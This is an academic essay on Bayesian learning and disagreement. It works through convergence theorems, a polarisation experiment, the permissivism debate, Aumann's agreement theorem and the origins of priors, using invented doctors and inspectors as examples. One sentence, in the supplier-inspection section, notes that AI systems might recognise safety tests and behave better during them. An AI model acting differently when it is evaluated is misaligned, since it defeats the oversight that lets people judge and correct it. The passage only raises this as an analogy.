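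Adam Elga replied in "Bayesian Humility" (2016) that a Bayesian may have such doubts if she rejects countable additivity. Ruth, in the example from Pomatto and colleagues, had such doubts. She gave probability one half to the coin landing only heads from some toss onwards, but probability zero to that change happening at any particular toss. She could know before the first toss that she would never learn from any evidence whether the change was coming, yet her opinion satisfied Savage's postulates.

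Elga's reply defends Bayesians against the charge of arrogance, but it leaves personalists without a guarantee of convergence. If Ruth can be coherent while certain that she will never learn the truth, coherence can't ensure that she and Karl will reach it together. Personalists can either require countable additivity and accept the certainty Belot criticised, or drop that requirement and accept that some coherent people will not expect to converge.

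Savage's theorem for a finite list of hypotheses avoids this choice, because it needs only finite additivity. Part of Earman's complaint also doesn't apply to this theorem or to Hawthorne's bounds. For example, if a coin really has a 60% chance of landing heads, there is a 95% chance that 640 tosses will favour that hypothesis over a fair coin by more than 100 to 1, whatever the people watching believed beforehand. A personalist who follows de Finetti can't say quite this, because he doesn't think that coins have chances. He can say only that everyone who accepts the hypothesis should accept the calculation.

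### Why this evidence supports this theory

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, wanted a theory of confirmation to explain the arguments scientists give, such as Newton's argument for gravitation. Part of Newton's argument uses the fact that the Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone on the ground. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/60², or 0.0027 metres per second per second. Calculating the acceleration from the Moon's distance and orbital period also gives 0.0027.

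People who find this persuasive can point to the match between the two numbers. A convergence theorem shows that, under certain conditions, they and their colleagues will eventually agree, but it doesn't explain why the Moon's orbit is evidence for gravitation and the Moon's colour isn't. Glymour complained that Bayesians describe how one person learns, whereas a scientific argument is supposed to give reasons to anyone who accepts its premises.

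A Bayesian can answer that the match matters because of the likelihood ratio, not the convergence theorem. Newton's theory makes the match almost certain. If the Moon's motion had nothing to do with falling stones, a match this close would be a coincidence with a probability of perhaps one in a hundred. The match therefore multiplies the odds on Newton's theory by about 100. This seems a reasonable account of why the argument is persuasive. But the figure of one in a hundred depends on a judgement about how the Moon might have moved if Newton were wrong, and we can't make that judgement from the Moon's orbit alone.

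Bayesians have more trouble explaining how evidence that people already have can support a theory. Physicists had known about Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it, and they took this as strong support for the theory. If they were already certain of the orbit (E), then P(E) = 1 and P(H | E) = P(H), so conditionalising on it could not raise the probability of the theory (H). Some Bayesians reply that what the physicists learned in 1915 was that the theory implies the orbit. Others ask what probability the theory would have had if the physicists had not known about the orbit. Both replies may work, but neither comes from the convergence theorems, which are about what happens as new data arrive.

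Glymour preferred to deduce instances of some of a theory's hypotheses from the evidence together with its other hypotheses. For example, a scientist can use Newton's laws of motion to calculate the Moon's acceleration from its orbit, and that acceleration is an instance of the inverse-square law. This explains why the orbit is relevant to the law without mentioning anyone's degree of belief. The argument can be public and impersonal, but it still depends on a similarity judgement. The scientist must assume that the laws of motion hold in the heavens as well as on Earth, and so must have decided that the Moon is like a stone in the respects that matter.

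### What each side keeps

The theorems all start from people's prior judgements and show how those judgements will change, so none of them produces a prediction without prior judgements. They therefore don't refute Hesse's claim. The theorems apply more widely without the assumption of repeated trials, but somebody still has to judge what results in adults imply about children.

A substantial part of the personalists' answer also holds. Ruth and Karl disagreed by 24 percentage points about the first child, and the evidence from ten children removed most of the difference. They needed only to agree on what each theory implied about the children they treated, without first settling who was right about children or finding a justification for induction. Where people can collect evidence of this kind, large differences between their priors may soon stop mattering.

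Bandyopadhyay and Brittan contrast the personalists with objective Bayesians, who hold that rationality requires more than coherence. An objective Bayesian might require any two doctors with no evidence about children to assign the same probability that children respond like adults. If the rule set this probability at one half, Ruth and Karl would both forecast 0.65 for the first child before treating any children. But their agreement would come from the rule, and the evidence from the 10,000 adults could not show that one half was the right figure.

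## When does shared evidence leave people as far apart as before, or further?

In the drug trial, Ruth and Karl agreed on how probable each result would be under each theory. People can disagree about that too, and then more evidence may drive them apart. Suppose Ruth and Karl are now inspectors, and each gives even odds that a supplier is honest. Both think honest suppliers pass 90% of inspections. Ruth thinks dishonest suppliers pass only 50%, because they cut corners. Karl thinks they pass 95%, because they find out what inspectors look for.

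The supplier passes 20 inspections in a row. For Ruth, each pass multiplies the odds that the supplier is honest by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so she ends up more than 99.99% sure of it. For Karl, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, so his confidence falls to 25%. They began with the same opinion of the supplier, and both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

The table shows what happens over a longer run if the supplier's true pass rate is 95%.

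| Inspections | Passes | Ruth: supplier is honest | Karl: supplier is honest | Ruth: next inspection is a pass | Karl: next inspection is a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 70% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 20 | over 99.99% | 25% | 90% | 93.7% |
| 100 | 95 | over 99.99% | 16% | 90% | 94.2% |
| 500 | 475 | over 99.99% | 0.02% | 90% | 95.0% |

Their forecasts of the next inspection start 22.5 percentage points apart and end 5 points apart, while their opinions about the supplier go from identical to opposite.

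Absolute continuity fails here because Karl gives a 50% chance to a long-run pass rate of 95%, while Ruth gives it no chance. She allows only 90% and 50%. Of those two rates, 90% fits the results better, so she becomes sure that the supplier is honest. No pass rate could convince both inspectors that the supplier is dishonest. If the long-run rate is between about 73% and 93%, both become sure that the supplier is honest. Above that range only Ruth does, and below it only Karl does.

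An honest supplier who passes 90% of inspections is hard to tell apart from a dishonest one who passes 95% by inspection alone. Two inspectors who disagree about whether a supplier is honest would therefore forecast similar pass rates, and a manager who compared only their forecasts would think they nearly agreed. Their disagreement matters when the manager has to decide something that inspections don't test, such as whether to leave the supplier unsupervised for a year. A similar worry arises with AI systems that might recognise a safety test and behave better during it.

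Other evidence could help. If the manager finds that suppliers later caught cheating had passed 95% of their inspections, Ruth has a good reason to change her figure. She could still reply that suppliers who get caught differ from those who don't, and Karl would then have to argue about how similar the two groups are.

### Doubt about what the evidence means

Ruth would never doubt her figures after a supplier passed 950 or more of 1,000 inspections, even though a supplier with a true pass rate of 90% has less than one chance in ten million of doing so. She would keep her figures because a rate of 50% fits that record far worse.

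Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, object that standard models of learning assume people attribute any surprising frequency to chance, however large the sample. Real people start to question what the evidence means. For example, nuclear residue at three sites in a country would look like strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would suggest that the measurements were faulty.

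In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, nobody can directly observe the true state, which in this example is whether the supplier is honest. Everyone sees the same endless series of signals, the inspection results. Each person judges the signals exchangeable given the state, but is unsure how often each kind of supplier would pass. She has one probability density for the long-run pass rate of honest suppliers, f_H, and another for dishonest ones, f_D. The model's "full support" assumption is that neither density is zero at any pass rate.

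After endless inspections, everyone knows the long-run pass rate, ρ. Each person's odds are then

posterior odds on honesty = prior odds × f_H(ρ) / f_D(ρ)

In Savage's theorem, the likelihood ratio grows without limit as observations accumulate. Here the whole endless series counts as a single observation, ρ, with a finite likelihood ratio, so the prior always keeps some influence. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the final difference need not be tiny, even when people are nearly sure how to interpret the signals.

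Suppose Ruth is 99.9% sure that honest suppliers pass within half a percentage point of 80% of inspections, and dishonest ones within half a point of 20%. Karl is equally sure of 82% and 18%, with the same margins. Each gives the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that inspections reveal nothing about honesty, so that either kind of supplier could have any pass rate. Ruth starts with a probability of one third that the supplier is honest, and Karl with two thirds. The supplier then passes exactly 80% of inspections.

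| Inspections | Passes | Ruth: supplier is honest | Karl: supplier is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 800 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 20,000 | 16,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |

A thousand inspections are too few to reliably distinguish a pass rate of 80% from one of 82%, so both inspectors take the record as strong evidence of honesty. Twenty thousand are enough, and Karl can now tell that the pass rate isn't one he expected from either kind of supplier. He decides that inspections are no evidence about honesty and goes back to his prior. If the rate had been 82%, Ruth would have gone back to hers. Whatever the long-run rate is, at least one of them goes back, and they end up about a third apart or more.

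Both will eventually forecast that the supplier will pass 80% of future inspections. Their forecasts merge by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which applies because full support makes their opinions about the inspections absolutely continuous. The theorem doesn't cover their opinions about the supplier's honesty, because inspections never reveal it directly.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that every standard model is fragile in this way. Any uncertainty about the signals, however small, can take a form that leaves both people nearly certain that their final opinions will differ by more than some fixed amount. Each is also nearly certain that she will learn the truth herself, so she doubts that the other person will. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that when the uncertainty is small enough, opinions stay close for a long time before they separate, as Ruth's and Karl's do at 1,000 inspections.

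Some forms of uncertainty don't have this effect. Suppose Ruth and Karl both start with even odds that a supplier is honest. Ruth's best guess is that honest suppliers pass 60% of inspections and dishonest ones 40%, while Karl's is 80% and 20%. The supplier passes 60%. This is 20 points from Karl's figure for honest suppliers and 40 from his figure for dishonest ones, so he should lean towards thinking the supplier is honest.

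How far he leans depends on how quickly his probability density falls as the rate moves away from his best guess. If it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the likelihood ratio is more than 20 billion to one, and he agrees with Ruth. If it falls with the square of the distance, the ratio is only (40/20)², or 4 to 1, and he stops at 80%. If he were surer of his figures, the ratio would rise further under the normal distribution but stay at 4 to 1 under the inverse-square one.

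Slowly falling densities are fairly common, because people are often unsure how wrong their best guess might be, which makes large errors more probable. But the disagreement these densities cause between Ruth and Karl would shrink to nothing if their best guesses came together. So the result is less worrying for people who nearly agree on what the evidence means than for people like the inspectors who disagreed about cheats from the start.

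### Agreement or complete polarisation

Absolute continuity can also hold in part. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, divide one person's opinion into a part that satisfies the condition and a part that breaks it completely. For Karl's probabilities Q, compared with Ruth's, this gives

Q = δQᵃ + (1 − δ)Qˢ

Qᵃ is the part of Karl's opinion that satisfies the condition, and Qˢ gives probability 1 to something that Ruth considers impossible. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far his opinion satisfies the condition.

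Under their "consensus-or-polarization law", Karl must give probability δ to merging with Ruth and probability 1 − δ to polarising, meaning that the total variation distance between their probabilities goes to 1. He must give probability 0 to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever. When δ is 1, this is Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

In the first inspection example, Karl gives a probability of one half to a pass rate of 90%, which Ruth also allows, and one half to 95%, which she rules out. So δ is one half, and he thinks there is an even chance that their forecasts of all future inspections will merge. If the rate is 95%, the distance between those forecasts goes to 1, even though their forecasts of any single inspection are only 5 percentage points apart. In QuantEcon's simulation of 40 coins, every distance also ended near 0 or 1.

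The proof treats Karl's opinion as if a coin with bias δ had chosen between the two parts. If the coin chose Qᵃ, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. If it chose Qˢ, Karl is certain of something that Ruth considers impossible, and no evidence can change either person's opinion about it. The law requires countable additivity and evidence that eventually settles every question at issue. Ruth must also give a positive probability to any finite set of results that Karl considers possible, so that she can conditionalise on whatever he learns.

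People can also move apart after a single piece of evidence. Nielsen and Stewart show that this happens exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person who already thinks the hypothesis more probable and below 1 for the other. In their example, two experts forecast an election between two parties with two candidates each. They give the first party probabilities of 5/12 and 7/12, and then learn who won the primaries. The first party's winner is the candidate that the expert with the lower probability thought weakest of all four and the other expert thought strongest, so their probabilities move to 1/3 and 2/3.

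Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rational people who share all their evidence can still disagree for ever or grow further apart. They question whether rationality requires absolute continuity as well as coherence, because in problems with continuous quantities there is no single opinion with which everyone else's could be absolutely continuous. The condition is also a poor measure of how reasonable a disagreement is, since it can allow two people to give the same event probabilities of 99% and 1% but does not allow them to give it probabilities of one in a million and zero.

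In this argument, rationality requires only coherence and conditionalisation. Nielsen and Stewart accept that a reader may instead conclude that good scientific method requires more. But they doubt that any further requirement would guarantee agreement, because the usual candidates fix only a small part of a person's probabilities.

### The capital-punishment experiment

Although polarisation can be rational, people who polarise may not be reasoning rationally. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, suspected that people accept evidence they like and look for flaws in the rest. They recruited 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment and showed them two invented studies. One seemed to show that the death penalty deters crime, and the other that it doesn't.

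According to Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, students read a summary of each study, then further details and criticisms. They rated the change in their beliefs on a scale from −8 to +8. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty believed more strongly that it deters crime, and opponents believed it less, whichever study they read first.

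Supporters and opponents also differed by about 2.5 points on a 17-point scale when they rated how convincing a study was and how well the researchers had carried it out. In their written comments, students mostly criticised the study that went against their own view.

Lord and colleagues accepted this difference in ratings, as they accepted that a person may reasonably doubt a report of a herbal cure for cancer because of what she already believes. But they objected to students using their beliefs to decide which study to trust, and then using that study to strengthen the same beliefs. Ross and a colleague later wrote that this contrasted with "any normative strategy imaginable" for learning from evidence.

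Later work raised doubts about how common the effect is. Students in the 1979 experiment estimated how much their own views had changed, and people may misremember their earlier views or exaggerate the change. Lord and colleagues also didn't report how much the answers varied, which makes the smaller differences hard to assess. In four further studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarisation in the changes people reported in their views on capital punishment, and it was generally stronger among those with extreme attitudes.

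*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that mixed evidence does polarise people, but not often. It counted people as polarised only if they moved from a moderate position to an extreme one, not if they started neutral and took a side.

### How mixed evidence could strengthen both sides

Jern and colleagues showed that a Bayesian could behave much as the students did. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, but only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters crime, but an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Each therefore expects to disagree with most experts.

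Alice and Bob agree on how reliable studies are. If the experts are right, a study's result is correct 90% of the time. If the experts are wrong, their bias affects the results, and a study is equally likely to find for or against deterrence. Mixed results therefore suggest that the experts are wrong, because one study for deterrence followed by one against it has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, if they are wrong, but only 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, if they are right.

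That gives Alice a reason to believe in deterrence, because she thinks the experts probably doubt it. If the death penalty deters crime, the probability of the mixed results, averaged over what the experts might think, is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 1.8, which raises her probability of deterrence from 80% to 88%. Bob's ratio is the inverse, so his probability falls from 20% to 12%.

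If the study against deterrence comes first, Alice drops to 67% and then rises to 88% after the other study, while Bob drops from 20% to 7% and then rises to 12%. Most of the students' answers followed this pattern: both groups moved in the same direction after one study but were further apart after two. However, when the study against deterrence came second, supporters became slightly more confident when they should have become less confident.

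Jern and colleagues also give a simpler explanation. Suppose the death penalty's effect on crime has four possible strengths, and only the top two count as "deterring crime". Each study has a 70% chance of reporting the true strength. Alice thinks a very strong effect is most likely, and Bob a very weak one. Both read the same two studies, one reporting a very strong effect and the other a very weak one. Each treats the study reporting the strength they thought less likely as an error, so Alice's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 85%, while Bob's falls from 20% to 15%.

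Two people can't move in opposite directions if they agree on how probable the evidence is given the hypothesis alone. In both explanations, Alice and Bob have different priors for something else that affects the evidence, which is the experts' opinion in one and the strength of the effect in the other. Such divergence needn't be rare, since beliefs diverged in 5% to 12% of cases when Jern and colleagues chose the probabilities at random in models of this kind.

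More studies might never bring Alice and Bob together. If half of a very large number of studies support deterrence, both will be sure that the experts are wrong, but they still won't know what the experts think. Alice will stay at 94% and Bob at 6%, while both forecast an even chance that the next study will support deterrence.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results don't rule out that the students reasoned like this, and so don't prove that they were irrational.

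### Telling rational divergence from biased reading

In the Bayesian account, Alice and Bob diverge rationally if each changes their opinion by the amount their earlier probabilities require. Their reading of the evidence is biased if they change it to protect a conclusion. Both can lead to the same final opinions, so researchers can't tell which has happened if they ask only what people believe before and after seeing the evidence.

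Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. It can be sensible to examine a surprising argument closely, but someone who looks harder for flaws will usually find more of them, and she will judge the argument unfairly if she doesn't allow for the extra effort.

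A stricter test fixes the likelihoods before people see the results. Jern and colleagues did this with 417 people and an invented medical case. A patient had one of four diseases, which were divided into two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was. Participants judged which class the patient's disease belonged to and then saw two conflicting test results. In one version, one result pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest, which was in the other class. A Bayesian would dismiss the result pointing to the rarest disease as a probable error and become more confident in her first judgement.

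When the researchers also asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% of participants became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group whose results gave only the class. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. Participants' priors influenced how they read the tests, but many participants did not follow Bayes' rule.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people. About 45% of the experimental group became more certain, compared with 31% of the control group, but the average change did not differ significantly between the groups. A Bayesian who started at 65% would have reached 83%, so people polarised less than they should have.

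They then gave 1,206 people similar problems and told half of them that one of the answers would raise their taxes. This had no significant effect on how people responded to the test results, which is evidence against motivated reasoning in this task. But an imaginary tax is probably a much weaker motive than a long-held opinion about the death penalty.

Researchers could test the explanation of the 1979 results more directly by telling everyone what the experts think. If Alice and Bob both knew that most experts doubted deterrence, the mixed results would raise Alice's estimate from 80% to 92% and Bob's from 20% to 41%. If supporters and opponents still moved apart, the divergence would need another explanation.

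Another test uses the martingale property, which here means that a Bayesian can't expect her own probability to rise or fall on average. Alice starts at 80% and thinks the first study is equally likely to support deterrence or not. Support would raise her probability to 93% and the opposite result would lower it to 67%, so the average is still 80%. If she expected to become more confident whatever the study found, she would be breaking Bayes' rule. The martingale property applies only to her own forecast, because someone who thought the study more likely to find against deterrence would expect her to become less confident on average. To run this test, researchers therefore have to ask people to predict their own changes.

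The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks many people would fail this test. He argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's opinions often shift predictably as they sort themselves into like-minded groups. In *Rational Polarization*, he points out that different background beliefs, like those in Jern and colleagues' models, can't make such shifts rational under standard Bayesian assumptions.

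Dorst doesn't conclude that the people are irrational. He drops one of those assumptions in his own model and proves that predictable polarisation can be rational, but only when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it isn't obvious. A student who could have predicted that reading about the death penalty would strengthen her opinion might therefore have been rational, if it was unclear how much the flaws in each study should count.

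## Can a prior judgement itself be shown to be wrong?

Before the drug trial, Ruth gave a 90% probability that children respond to the drug as adults do, and Karl gave 10%. If regulators forbid testing it on children, no new result will bring their estimates together. Karl could still try to persuade Ruth that 90% was the wrong starting probability, though philosophers disagree about whether there is a right one.

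### One rational opinion or several

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any given claim. If Uniqueness is true and Ruth and Karl have the same evidence, at least one of them is irrational. Permissivism is the view that some bodies of evidence permit several rational attitudes. Personalists are extreme permissivists, since they allow any coherent prior.

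In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism with an example from Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that most of them are irrational. Alvin Goldman had noted that two people rarely share all their evidence, because they have led different lives. Schoenfield replies that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers, which palaeontologists can easily share. If the layout of grocery stores in Ohio also counted as evidence about dinosaurs, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who knows those stores well.

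Her other argument is about precision and doesn't depend on anyone's private evidence. If uniqueness applies to degrees of belief, each person's evidence fixes one exact probability that, for example, more than three hundred elephants exist. Rules such as "prefer the best explanation" are too vague to determine that probability, and Carnap failed to find rules that could. A defender of uniqueness therefore has to say that a vast number of exact probabilities are correct, with nothing to explain why.

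The main argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. If the evidence permits a doctor to believe or disbelieve that a drug works in children, she could apparently ignore the trials and take a pill that randomly gives her one of the two beliefs. Roger White, a leading defender of uniqueness, used the example of such a pill to argue that permissivists can't explain why she should bother with the evidence.

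Schoenfield answers that people have different standards for judging evidence, which for a Bayesian are their priors, and that each person considers her own standards a good guide to the truth. Ruth doesn't think Karl's 10% is as good as her 90%. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if children respond like adults and 0 if they don't. Using her own probabilities, Ruth expects a penalty of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09, if she keeps her forecast, and 0.73 if she adopts Karl's. This explains why she shouldn't take the pill. But Karl can do the same calculation in favour of his own forecast, so these results give an onlooker no reason to side with either of them.

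Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a different problem, about opinions at the edge of the rational range. Suppose that rational opinions about the drug run from 40% to 70% and that Ruth is at 70%. She can't be certain where the range ends, so she should think 69% more likely to be rational than 70%. It seems irrational to keep an opinion while thinking that another is more likely to be rational, so 70% isn't permitted. A permissivist could reply that Ruth wants her opinion to be accurate, and that by her own standards 70% is still the best estimate.

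Permissivists don't have to accept every coherent prior, because we can sometimes be confident that a probability is wrong without knowing which one is right. In 1956 the philosopher Patrick Suppes imagined a man who had bought grapes at a store fifteen times and always found them green or ripe, never rotten. Suppes thought it would be unreasonable for the man to give a probability of 2/3 that the next grapes would be rotten, although he couldn't say what the best probability was. Carnap's λ-system, with equal starting weights for the three states, also rules out 2/3: it gives about 6% with λ = 3, 22% with λ = 30, and never more than a third.

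Some Bayesians take a similar position on scientific theories. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010), in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*, require simpler equations to have higher priors, but allow several ways of assigning them. One gives a straight line 50%, a quadratic curve 25% and a cubic 12.5%. Another gives them about 63%, 23% and 9%. Someone who gave the cubic the highest prior would break the rule, but two people who followed it could still assign different priors.

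If uniqueness is true but nobody can work out the one rational probability, Ruth and Karl are hardly better off than if permissivism is true. Even Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal.

### Norton's material theory

According to the philosopher John Norton's material theory of induction, facts about the subject matter justify each induction, and no single logic covers them all. In a 2003 paper, he contrasted bismuth with wax. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally have the same melting point. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we can't infer that all wax does, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, so if we judged them only by their form, we would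 have to accept or reject both.

Norton makes the same point about probability in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. Carnap first gave every possible distribution of a property among a set of individuals the same probability, which made it impossible to learn about one individual from the others. He then gave higher starting probabilities to distributions in which individuals are alike. Norton argues that the laws of probability favour neither choice, and that Carnap did not need probabilities to state his assumption that the individuals were correlated.

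This is close to Hesse's view, but Norton treats the assumption as a claim about the world. Eagle agrees with Norton that inductions depend on their content, and gives the example of the Himalayas. We know they will keep rising because the Indian plate is pushing into the Tibetan plateau. If geology worked differently, the same prediction might come true without anyone having known it.

Norton's approach gives Ruth and Karl something to investigate. Suppose the drug's effect depends on a liver enzyme that breaks it down. Researchers can test, without giving any child the drug, whether the enzyme is as active in children as in adults. If it is, Karl should probably move a long way towards Ruth's view. The similarity judgement that divided them has become a factual question on which they can share evidence.

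But researchers would have to measure the enzyme in some children and then infer that it is equally active in others, which brings back Hesse's problem of the next instance. Chemists also learned that elements have uniform melting points by testing samples. So the fact that justifies one induction comes from other inductions, which must be justified by further facts. Norton accepts this, and has compared these inductions to an arch whose stones hold each other up. Hesse's network of laws and classifications has much the same structure.

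The material theory therefore still depends on prior judgements, but they are now about the facts that support a prediction. This can still be useful, because people who disagree about a drug may agree about enzymes. The theory also replaces Hesse's clustering postulate, a single assumption about all of nature, with many local assumptions that people can test one at a time. But it doesn't provide a numerical probability. Two people can accept that children's enzymes usually work like adults', and that this is a reason to expect the drug to work in a child, yet still forecast 70% and 80%.

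### People who start with the same prior

Ruth and Karl have the same evidence but different priors. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann considered the reverse case, in which two people have the same prior but different evidence. He proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

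In his illustration, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The first sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The second sees tails and puts that probability at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ruth and Karl each estimate the probability that it is either the 1 or the 4. Ruth learns only whether the card is in the lower or upper pair. Karl learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1. Ruth knows it is the 1 or the 2, so her probability is one half. Karl knows it isn't the 4, so his is one third. Each can work out the other's number. But Karl thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Ruth would not know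 his number, so the numbers aren't common knowledge.

If Karl now announces "one third", Ruth learns nothing new. But when she replies "still one half", he learns that the card isn't the 3, because if it were, she would have known from his announcement that it was neither a 1 nor a 4. He changes his estimate to one half, and they agree.

The proof uses the most specific fact that is common knowledge between Ruth and Karl. This fact covers every situation that either of them considers possible, or thinks the other might consider possible, and so on. Ruth's information could distinguish several cases within it. If she gives the event the same probability in every case, that is also its probability given the common fact alone, because an average of equal numbers is that number. The same holds for Karl. Since they started with the same prior, they must give the event the same probability given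 the common fact, so their two numbers are equal.

Real people may have far more to tell each other than which card they saw. One might expect that they would have to talk for years, but Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that the amount they know makes no difference to the limit he found. If two people with the same prior take turns to announce their current estimates, then after at most

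1 / (δε²)

messages they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ according to their shared prior. To agree to within 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 75%, they need no more than 64 messages. Even if each message contains only two bits, which say whether the speaker's estimate is high, medium or low, the number needed grows in the same way as ε and δ shrink, though Aaronson's proven limit is much larger.

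The limit exists because each announcement leaves the listener at least as well informed as the speaker was. While the two are still likely to differ by more than ε, each message raises the average square of their estimates by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so this average can't exceed 1 and must eventually stop rising.

People in ordinary arguments don't behave as if they shared a prior and trusted each other. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they had the same prior and trusted each other, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but hardly anyone expects that from an opponent. Aumann suggested that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors. If they don't, and they still disagree after telling each other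 their estimates honestly and repeatedly, they must have started from different priors.

### Where the priors came from

Aaronson asks what could have made the priors differ. If the answer is Ruth's teachers, we can take her prior from before she met them and treat her later opinions as posteriors, based on different experiences. If we keep going back, only differences present at conception remain, and it is hard to see why Ruth should trust an opinion if different genes would have given her the opposite one.

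In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) imagines each person with a "pre-prior", which describes what she would have believed before she knew which prior she would get. He requires her prior to match the result of conditionalising her pre-prior on which priors she and everyone else got.

Suppose Ruth thinks that a gene for optimism, inherited by chance, gave her the 90% prior about children and left Karl with 10%. She also thinks that the two could just as easily have been the other way round. Hanson's condition requires her pre-prior to give a 90% probability that children respond like adults if she got the optimistic prior, and 10% if Karl did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she got the optimistic prior, given that children do respond like adults, is

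(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

She must therefore believe that the draw was more likely to make her an optimist if optimism about this drug was correct, which nobody who accepts ordinary genetics believes. If she admits that the draw had nothing to do with the drug, Hanson's condition requires her to have the same prior as Karl.

So people who meet the condition can keep different priors only if they disagree about where the priors came from. Ruth must think that her prior came from a process that tracks the truth, and that Karl's prior tracks the truth only to the extent that it varies with hers. Many people seem to think something like this about themselves. Aaronson mentions a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better than their average colleague.

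A personalist can answer that coherence doesn't require anyone to have a pre-prior. Ruth didn't start out with no opinions and then learn which ones she had been given, so she has no earlier belief to update. Aaronson, who rejects the assumption of a common prior, adds that working out what you would expect if you had another person's prior is very different from adopting that prior. He doesn't think every prior is rational, since "rational" would then mean nothing, but he doubts that only one is.

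Some people worry that they hold their religious beliefs only because of where they grew up. Schoenfield argues that when the evidence permits more than one opinion, learning that such an influence caused yours need not make you much less confident. But this can't be right for every influence. Hanson mentions someone who is convinced that fleas sing, and then learns that an experimenter altered her brain to give her odd beliefs. It would be strange for her to stay convinced merely because her opinions were still coherent.

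Hanson's argument seems strongest in cases like this, where a person accepts that the source of her prior had no connection with the truth. Even then, it doesn't determine what she should believe instead. If Ruth and Karl both attributed their priors to their genes, the condition would require their priors to match, but they could match at 10%, 50% or 90%.

### Criticising a prior in practice

Karl can question Ruth's 90% without settling these disputes, by asking where it came from. Perhaps she remembers ten similar drugs, nine of which worked equally well in adults and children. Her prior then rests on old evidence that Karl can examine, and he may point out that six of the ten were vaccines. Or perhaps she got it from a lecturer who was repeating a manufacturer's brochure. The manufacturer would probably have printed the same claim whether or not it was true, so the brochure gives her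 little reason to believe it. A poor source is a reason to hold a prior less firmly, but it doesn't prove the prior wrong, because the claim could still be true.

Karl can also compare Ruth's prior with her other opinions. Suppose Ruth says that children can respond like adults only if the liver enzyme is equally active in both, and she gives equal activity a 60% probability. She can't also give a 90% probability to children responding like adults, because a claim can't be more probable than something it requires. Even a strict personalist has to accept this criticism. But Ruth can restore coherence by lowering the 90% or raising the 60%, and the laws of probability don't determine which she should change.

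If Ruth and Karl have made similar forecasts before, he can check how those turned out. Suppose that for each of twenty earlier drugs, Ruth gave a 90% chance that children would respond like adults and Karl gave 10%, and that children did respond like adults to fourteen of them. The table shows their average penalties under the squared-distance rule, where lower is better, and the penalties of two people who each gave the same moderate probability for every drug.

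| Forecast for every drug | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 90% (Ruth) | 0.25 |
| 10% (Karl) | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |

Ruth did much better than Karl, but no better than someone who said 50% every time. She was right that a drug was more likely than not to work alike in both groups, but she was far too confident. If each drug had an independent 90% chance of working alike in both groups, the chance of fourteen or fewer successes would be only about 1%. She has good reason to start lower with the next drug, and Karl has good reason to start much higher.

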